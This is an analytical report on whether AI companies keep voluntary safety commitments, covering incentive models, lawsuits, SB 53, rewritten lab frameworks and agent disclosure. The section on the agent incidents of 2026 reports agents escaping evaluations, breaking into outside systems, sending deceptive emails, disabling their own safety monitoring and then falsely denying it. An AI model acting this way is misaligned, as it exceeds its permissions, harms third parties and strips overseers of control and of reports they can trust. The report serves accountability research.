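Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, p the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L the company's loss if they do. A company that cares only about money gains by keeping its promise when:

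C < pL

Suppose the network block costs the lab $20 million in slower research, and a public breach would cost it $100 million in lost contracts and legal bills. Keeping the promise saves the lab money only if p, the chance that a breach becomes public, is above 0.2. If p is 0.1, the expected loss from a breach is $10 million, so breaking the promise is cheaper. If an audit raises p to 0.3, the expected loss rises to $30 million, and keeping the block is cheaper.

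An audit raises p only if its findings reach someone who can impose a loss. If an auditor finds 60% of breaches, half of those findings must reach customers, courts or officials for p to be 0.3. The December commitments under the White House accord don't require the labs to publish audit results, so those audits may change p very little.

The cost of keeping a promise can also rise sharply just before a release:

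| What keeping the promise costs the lab | C | Chance of exposure needed, if L is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Slower research | $20 million | Above 20% |
| The same, plus a ten-day delay at $5 million a day | $70 million | Above 70% |
| The same, plus $40 million from customers who move to a rival during the delay | $110 million | Even certain exposure isn't enough |

The last row shows the effect of competition. A lab with no rivals would only delay its sales by ten days and might recover most of them later, but a lab whose rival releases a similar model that week could permanently lose some customers. The audit that worked in the first row has no effect here unless L also rises.

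Real companies don't decide this neatly. Nobody inside the lab knows p or L, and a manager with a bonus tied to the launch date may leave before the company suffers any loss. Some people also keep promises because they believe in them. But the model helps to sort the incentives, since each one has to lower C, raise p or raise L to work.

### Customers and insurers

The simplest way for a customer to impose a loss is to leave. Suppose the refund agent's vendor has 200 customers who each pay $50,000 a year, and 60 of them have contracts that require a valid certificate. If the vendor loses its certificate, those 60 could leave, and it would lose $3 million a year. The other 140 may be just as unhappy, but without such a clause they may have to keep paying until their contracts end.

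A contract also turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If the vendor's website promises human approval of every refund above $50, the shop can copy that sentence into the contract, along with the right to see the logs and to leave if the vendor breaks the promise. The shop can then sue over a breach without waiting for a regulator.

This works less well against frontier labs. Almost all the agents in the 2025 index ran on models from three families, so a vendor that is angry with one lab has few alternatives, and switching would mean retesting its product on a new model. Large buyers have more power, and governments are among the largest. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law includes a "procurement gate", which would make safety requirements a condition of government business. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line review for the Institute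 for Security and Technology, points out that the gate relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet. Agencies that buy agents could already demand payment limits, complete logs and a way to stop the agent, and check each one before signing.

Insurers can raise L through the price and terms of a policy. An insurer might ask the vendor whether its payment system blocks large refunds. If the vendor falsely answers yes, the insurer may be able to refuse a later claim, leaving the vendor to pay for the accident. But insurance lowers L for a vendor that answers honestly and then becomes careless. If an accident costs $5 million and the policy covers all but the first $1 million, the vendor bears only a fifth of the loss until its premium rises. The insurer therefore has to check the controls during the policy as well as before it.

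### Investors

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public gives an unusually detailed account of what a lab thinks it could lose. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages (28%) describe risks, compared with about 15% or less of SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company also says it is unsure who would be liable for an agent's actions and how far its contracts would protect it.

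These warnings aren't promises, and they partly protect Anthropic, because investors who later lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned. Investors have a stronger claim when a prospectus states a fact. If a lab told them that it monitored all its internal agents, and it didn't, they could sue over the false statement.

Investors could also impose much bigger losses than any fine. If a company is worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price costs its owners $5 billion, or 50 times the L in the example. But the price might not fall. Shareholders might care more about the ten-day delay than about the missing network block, in which case going public would raise C as well as L.

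Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any other lab could hurt its business, so it has a financial reason to want its rivals to keep their promises. But some of the damage from an incident may fall on competitors that did nothing wrong, so the lab that causes it has less reason to be careful than if it bore all the damage itself.

### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face breach

On 29 September 2026, the day the six companies signed the accord, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and that its staff caused the intrusion knowingly or in "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

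For agents, the most important part of the case may be a California law in force since January 2026. Under it, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, that would be an obvious defence whenever an agent exceeded its permissions. LASST still has to prove everything else, including what OpenAI's staff knew.

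The case also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to impose a loss. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hasn't sued. LASST has to show that it suffered an injury of its own, according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), from the AI incident-tracking site Bot Mutiny. LASST argues that its staff lost dozens of hours of other work to briefing regulators and the public on the breach, but a court might not accept this as an injury. LASST is also asking for an injunction rather than damages. This court order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. If OpenAI lost and then broke the order, it could face penalties for contempt of court.

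Unlike LASST's hacking claim, the case that California brought against OpenAI on 16 November depends on what the company promised. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. California also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

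The state relies on two general laws. Its unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, so a false assurance about safety can be illegal even though no law required the company to give one. Its public nuisance law covers dangers to the community, regardless of what the company said about them. The court has not yet ruled on the state's allegations.

Florida has made a similar argument about a chatbot. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous advice, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to accept that oversight, and delay would become part of L instead of C.

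Laws against deception work better for claims about what a lab already does than for promises about what it will do. If a lab says "We monitor every internal agent," a prosecutor can compare that claim with the logs. If it says "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December" and misses the date, the prosecutor may have to show that it never meant to keep its word. Most of the December commitments are promises about the future. They become easier to enforce once a lab announces that it has met them, because the announcement is a factual claim that can be checked.

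These laws also give companies a reason to promise less, and a law that only punishes false statements can't stop a company from making no promises at all. After California's case, a careful lawyer might advise a lab to replace "constant oversight" with "appropriate safeguards", or to remove the sentence.

### California's frontier AI law

California has dealt with part of that problem by making labs publish their promises. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, applies its strictest duties to "large frontier developers", broadly the high-revenue companies that train the most powerful models. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises the main ones. A large frontier developer must:

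- write, follow and publish a frontier AI safety framework, and review it every year;
- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a short reason;
- publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

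The law lets a lab choose most of the tests and safeguards in its framework, much as the Seoul commitments did, but the lab then has to follow them. If it doesn't, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. In the EU, by contrast, the legal duties came before the code.

The penalty looks very small in the model. If L were only $1 million, a lab would spend at most $1 million on keeping its promise, even if it were certain to be caught. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but even $10 million would have been less than the $20 million cost of the network block. A lab that committed many violations could owe more. A finding that a lab broke its own framework could also add to its losses by helping customers, investors and other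 prosecutors.

SB 53 probably does more to raise p. Because labs have to publish each material change, an outsider can compare the old and new versions and ask why a safeguard disappeared. The White House accord has no such rule for the internal standards that labs will write under it. But penalties for breaking a framework also give a lab a reason to write one that is easy to follow. Having to publish changes makes it embarrassing to weaken a framework later, but a lab can avoid that embarrassment by starting with a weak one.

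The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already tried to use the law this way. It argues that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and then released its Astra models without them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53, such a complaint could only have embarrassed OpenAI, but now the attorney general can investigate it as a possible violation.

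The law has two large gaps for agents. First, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that sent thousands of refunds to the wrong people would fall far short of that. Second, the late amendments exempted risk assessments of models used inside a lab from the public disclosure rules. The lab gives summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The best-known agent failure, the break-in at Hugging Face, began with agents running inside OpenAI, where the public can see least.

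OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The request may be partly self-interested, because a company that has just promised expensive repairs gains if its rivals have to make them too. But it still weakens the argument that such a law is unworkable for labs.

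### The threat of a stricter law

A company may also keep a promise because it fears what legislators will do if it doesn't. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn it into law later, and labs that dislike regulation could take this as a warning.

The threat of a strict law deters each lab less than it would deter the industry acting together. Suppose the law would cost each of the six signatories $300 million, and a lab can save $20 million by breaking its promise but makes the law five percentage points more likely. Its own expected loss is $15 million, less than it saves, while the expected loss across all six labs is $90 million. Each lab would therefore like the others to keep their promises well enough to prevent the law.

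Legislators also have to seem likely to act. A Senate bill on AI stalled in September 2026, and President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, so a lab could reasonably expect Congress to do little for a while. State legislation is a more credible threat. New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

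The threat of a law has little effect on a lab that wants one. OpenAI's June proposal would copy the main duties in the state laws into federal law. It would require large labs to hire an independent auditor every year and to let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the lab could go ahead. In the same month, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

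Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger AI system to help build the next one. In terms of the model, a wait that applies to everyone lowers the cost of caution, because a lab that pauses no longer loses customers to a rival that doesn't.

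David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because an audit that costs $1 million is trivial for Anthropic but could be a serious burden for a new competitor. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposal could act as a "tollbooth" for any startup that reaches the frontier. Whether they do depends on which companies the rules cover and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI specified neither. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect the public. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, paying for their first evaluations, and keeping labs from writing the tests they must pass.

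### Do promises prepare for law or delay it?

California offers strong evidence that voluntary promises make later laws easier to write. Labs had already published safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments when the state's SB 53 made them compulsory, so legislators didn't have to invent the idea. Khan similarly considers transparency rules the easiest part of OpenAI's proposal to put into practice because there are already frameworks and reports to copy. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step towards later laws, with companies designing their own safeguards and disclosing evidence, governments checking it, and legislators using what they learn. (Some contributors to their report joined Anthropic or OpenAI after doing this work.) If the accord's audits go well, they could likewise give Congress tested criteria and experienced auditors.

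The opposing argument is that promises make a problem look solved. A legislator who hears that six labs have hired auditors may decide to wait for the results, and the accord sets no date for those. The companies meant their 2023 commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, but more than three years later they have signed another voluntary text with the White House instead. The earlier promises didn't stop California from regulating, and it's hard to prove that they delayed federal legislation, because Congress might have failed to agree anyway.

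Promises seem to help most with the content of a law and least with its timing. OpenAI changed its mind on SB 53 after a serious breach rather than a successful period of self-regulation. A legislature that wanted a voluntary trial without an open-ended wait could set an end date in advance, for example by making published audits compulsory in 2028 unless it votes otherwise. Labs would then have a reason to develop good audit methods during the trial, because they would soon have to use them.

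The greatest risk of delay may come from a federal law that takes effect before its evaluations are ready. OpenAI's proposal would replace the state laws that cover the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel those laws quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop the evaluations meant to replace them. In the meantime, California could no longer penalise a lab for breaking its own framework, which would again be a voluntary promise. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal evaluations are ready.

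## Whether AI companies have kept their promises

Judging by public evidence, the largest AI labs have kept more of their promises than smaller companies have. Most of the companies that promised a safety framework have published one, although OpenAI and Anthropic later loosened the clauses that could have stopped a release. Outsiders know much less about what companies do in private. Several of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during the kind of safety testing that labs had promised to do, which exposed a gap in the promises themselves.

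### Scores for the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gets outsiders to attack its models and whether it limits which employees can reach the model weights. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

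The average score was 52%. (The body of the paper also gives 53% and 54%, but the company scores it lists average 52.5%.) OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 (seven companies) | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 (eight companies) | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (six companies) | 74% |
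| Not members (ten companies) | 41% |

Companies that signed early scored higher, but the date probably wasn't the reason. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The forum's members are mostly large labs with staff to write and publish policies, and the forum publishes guidance on safety frameworks.

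The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with what is now CAISI. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources.

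### Why the scores measure disclosure

A zero for weight security means that Wang and colleagues found no company document that settled whether the model was secure, so it doesn't show that the model could be stolen. Seven of the eight commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a lab has a good reason not to describe its defences in detail. Still, at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

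The scores can also be too generous. The commitment on watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio got full marks for it. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so a text-only company with 11 points out of 30 (37%) would have 7 out of 26 (27%) without them. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

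OpenAI received full marks in the study for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But a few months before the study's cut-off, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models from its reward programme. It also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. Overall, Stein-Perlman thought most companies had technically met most commitments, but often weakly, because the wording allowed it.

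The 52% is the share of indicators for which companies gave public evidence. The share of promises they kept could be higher or lower. Under this method, for example, a vendor that published a $50 refund limit but never enforced it would score higher than one that enforced the limit but published nothing.

### Who published a safety framework

The promise to publish a frontier safety framework is easier to check, since anyone can look for the document. Twenty companies made it, 16 at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies by the time of the summit, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2025, soon after the deadline, and still 12 in December 2025.

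METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter and counts all eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour the commitment.

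The signatories also promised to hold back models that were too dangerous. METR compared the 12 frameworks and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six set both kinds of conditions, and Cohere's sets neither.

Even a framework with the right headings may be too vague to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from older safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored low, which the researchers concede may be natural in a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for an auditor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed compliance,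 partly because no standardised audit exists.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

| | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: releasing risky models** | Don't release a model that presents more than a "medium" risk | A "high" risk model can go out with adequate safeguards; OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had released something similar |
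| **OpenAI: persuasion** | One of the risks the framework tracks | Handled through terms of service and monitoring of use |
| **Anthropic: stopping** | Don't train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Delay in defined situations that depend on what rivals are doing |
| **Anthropic: strictest safeguards** | Required once a model reaches a capability threshold | Recommended for the whole industry, with a more modest plan for Anthropic itself |

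The account of OpenAI's old and new release rules comes from Fortune (2025). OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models improved, and said it wanted to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. It dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society as a whole has to respond to AI persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

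The clause about rivals is harder to defend. A second dangerous model can add to the harm done by the first, for instance if it is cheaper or has weaker safeguards. The clause also gives every lab with a similar rule a reason to wait for another lab to go first and then follow.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with California's law and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

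Anthropic changed more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out what the whole industry should do and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

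- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation applies when one careless rival is close behind, which is also when a lab has the most to lose by waiting. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too, but that wording is too vague for an auditor to hold the company to it.

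Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly. And one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards, such as security that could stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if careful labs pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

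These are serious arguments, and the last could be correct. But competition was already foreseeable in 2023, and the old promise was valuable largely because it didn't depend on what rivals did. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and some had concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

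By its own account, Anthropic had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and keeping up with less careful rivals, so it is more accurate to say that it withdrew the promise than that it broke it. The difference may not matter much to someone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, since a promise gives little protection if the company can withdraw it just before keeping it would hurt its business.

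Smaller revisions raise the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, short deadlines led to rushed tests. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the requirements for its next security level, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated that level the same month. Anthropic said it changed the requirements because the main danger came from many people misusing a model, not from a few employees stealing one. That may be right, but an auditor who checked the company in June would have used an easier standard than one who checked it in April.

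Some promises in the 2026 policy are easier to check than the old promise to pause, because most of them come due on a schedule and outsiders don't have to wait for a crisis to find out whether Anthropic keeps them. Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap with goals that it grades in public. By April it had met two of those goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects. About once a year, an outside party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there.

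### What companies disclose about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, the latest edition, covers public information up to 31 December 2025. In it, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found none for 135 of the 240 entries.

| What the public could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
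| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Results on tests of what the agent can do | 9 |

Only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside testing. Agents for businesses were the least transparent group, with 66% of their safety information missing, compared with 44% for chat products. This matters to the shop because a refund agent is a business agent. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, had very high autonomy but no published safety evaluation of the agent and no documented outside testing.

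The four agent system cards all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce had also signed the 2023 commitments, but none of their agents in the index had its own system card.

This did not break any of their promises, because the 2023 commitment was to report on significant new models. The index's lead author said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

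The index has the same weakness as the study of the White House commitments, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Its figures are also nearly a year old, and several vendors have since obtained AIUC-1 certificates, which require outside testing.

### The agent incidents of 2026

At Seoul, OpenAI promised to assess the risks of its models before releasing them. The events that led to the Hugging Face breach began during a safety test of an unreleased model, when the OpenAI agents evaluating it started to coordinate.

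Similar incidents happened elsewhere. Nolan reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test incorrectly. The model broke into another company's system and made unauthorised changes to it. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by models in its own cyber evaluations, such as creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards.

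A lab that tests more agents for dangerous abilities has more chances to let one escape. The 2023 and Seoul commitments included testing but set no standard for containing the agents being tested. A better clause would be "Before each cyber evaluation, a second team attacks the barrier between the test and the internet, and the test does not start until the barrier holds." OpenAI had also assured the public that it kept its experimental models under strict control, and a California court has now been asked to decide whether that was true.

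In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's 2023 promise to share safety information with governments had no deadline and didn't mention victims, so it's hard to say that even a delay of about three months broke it. A promise to notify any affected organisation within 72 hours of discovering an incident would have made it clear whether OpenAI had kept its word, provided the company also had to record the time of discovery.

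In October, after signing the White House accord, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI was monitoring its models, as it had committed to do in the accord, but an agent shouldn't be able to change the system that monitors it. If OpenAI had claimed that "no agent has permission to alter its own monitoring," an auditor could have found that the claim was false by checking the permissions.

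Some of the companies' conduct fits their promises well. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents. Most of OpenAI's cases dated from May or June, so the reports were often months late, but rivals and auditors could still learn from them.

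Counting published incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because a lab that searches its logs thoroughly will find and report more than a lab that doesn't look. If readers treat 19 reports as proof that OpenAI is the worst lab, its rivals will learn to report fewer incidents.

### Whether the promises changed anything

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied had signed, so the study has no non-signatories for comparison. Adding some wouldn't settle whether signing changes what companies do, because companies that sign may already care more about safety, have more money to spend on it, or face more public attention.

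The Seoul frameworks offer better evidence because of their timing. Three existed before the summit, so it can't have prompted those. Nine more companies published frameworks between May 2024 and March 2025, and then the count stopped rising. If companies had published only because the idea was spreading, a few more would probably have followed by December. It looks more like they were meeting a deadline. But the EU was preparing its code in the same period, and companies with European customers may have been getting ready for that.

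Eight signatories of the Seoul promise didn't publish a framework, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which isn't on the list of signatories, produced one. Still, the promise probably caused several companies to publish frameworks. It is much harder to tell whether those companies then tested or guarded their models differently.

In a rare inside account of such an effect, Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed them to meet the next safety level in its own policy. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but an auditor could check the claim by reading the budget requests and launch decisions from early 2025 to see whether staff cited the policy when they asked for people or time.

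Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. That is plausible, but METR had introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic acknowledges designing its own policy in the same spirit. All three labs may have been following METR's proposal, in which case OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have adopted their policies without Anthropic's example.

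California's law and the EU code now call for similar frameworks, which makes it harder to tell whether voluntary promises change what labs do. If a lab's framework improves in 2026, the cause could be its promise, the law, the code or a recent breach. The effect of a voluntary promise should be easier to see where the law requires little, for example in the permissions that labs give their internal agents.

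### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The White House accord creates an opportunity, because six labs signed it and comparable companies such as Microsoft and Amazon did not. Researchers could measure both groups before and after the signatories' audits and compare the changes:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose a neutral team gives every company's coding agents the same tasks, each with an incentive to enter a server the agent isn't authorised to use.

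| | Before the audits | After the audits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Agents overstep in 8% of runs | 3% | −5 points |
| Others | 9% | 6% | −3 points |

The accord's estimated effect is a fall of two percentage points. The signatories' figure fell by five points, but three of those probably came from better models or new laws that affected everyone, so looking only at signatories would overstate the accord's effect.

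This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the accord, but OpenAI signed a few months after a very public failure and would probably have tightened its controls anyway. That would make the accord look more effective than it was. An error in the other direction is also likely, because Microsoft and Amazon offer agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an audit leads Anthropic to fix a model, Amazon's customers benefit too, and the gap between the groups shrinks. Researchers could test the assumption by checking whether the groups were changing at the same rate before September 2026, but few comparable measurements exist from that period.

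The comparison also covers only eight companies, six signatories and two non-signatories. The clearest possible result would be that all six signatories improved more than both non-signatories. Even that would be barely convincing, because it would happen one time in 28 (3.6%) if the accord had no effect and chance alone determined the ranking. With four non-signatories, the probability would fall to one in 210. Mistral AI and Cohere would be reasonable additions, though they are smaller than most of the signatories.

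Having one team run the same hidden tests on both groups of companies would be much better than comparing what they publish. Comparing published incidents wouldn't work, because audits should uncover more incidents at the signatories and make them look worse. Comparing published policies would only measure disclosure again. The team would need to run the first round of tests very soon, since the labs are due to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and may start fixing problems as soon as they know what an auditor will examine.

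An experiment inside the labs would give a clearer answer. Each signatory could list the teams that run agents, and an outside body could choose half of them at random for the first audit. If each lab listed 40 teams, the experiment would cover 240. Six months later, a second group of testers would attack every team's agents without knowing which teams had been audited. Until then, the audited teams would have to keep the findings to themselves, except for anything dangerous enough to need fixing everywhere at once. The result would show whether audits make agents safer, but not whether the labs would have hired auditors without the accord.

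## What voluntary programmes changed in other industries

Economists have long compared companies that joined voluntary programmes with companies that stayed out. The findings are discouraging for programmes that let members grade themselves, and mixed for programmes with outside certificates. Much of the best evidence comes from American factories. Since 1987 the larger ones have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not they joined a voluntary programme. Researchers therefore have a record of harm for both members and non-members, which nobody has for AI agents.

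### Who joins a voluntary programme

Suppose a pollution programme has no effect. Careful firms would cut their emissions by 8% a year anyway, and careless firms by 4%. The careful firms would have to change little to join, because they already meet most of the programme's requirements. If only they join, the programme will appear to double the rate of improvement.

The careless firms may want to join too, because membership makes good and bad firms look alike, and after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). If only the careless firms join, the same useless programme will appear to halve the rate of improvement.

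A study that ignores which firms join can therefore overstate or understate a programme's effect. Even a study that accounts for this can miss part of the effect. If firms fear that a failed programme will lead to a strict law for everyone, non-members may clean up too, which would narrow the gap between them and members.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

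The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company could meet the duty to keep reducing waste either by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but hadn't expelled any.

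King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the norm for its size and type. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After it began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

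The programme may have caused some of the non-members' progress, since it could have turned public attention towards the firms outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox gave a simpler explanation for the industry's overall progress, crediting public pressure and greater efficiency.

To account for selection, King and Lenox controlled for each firm's size, visibility and past emissions. They also ran a stricter test of how firms changed when they joined or left the programme. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in that test, though few firms had joined or left. Their evidence that the programme failed to help is therefore stronger than their evidence that it did harm.

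Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and handled selection differently. They looked for factors that pushed a firm to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were measuring. In their example, local pressure to clean up Dow Chemical's New Jersey plant makes membership more attractive to Dow. If Dow joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant also belongs to a member, even though conditions in Louisiana didn't prompt the decision.

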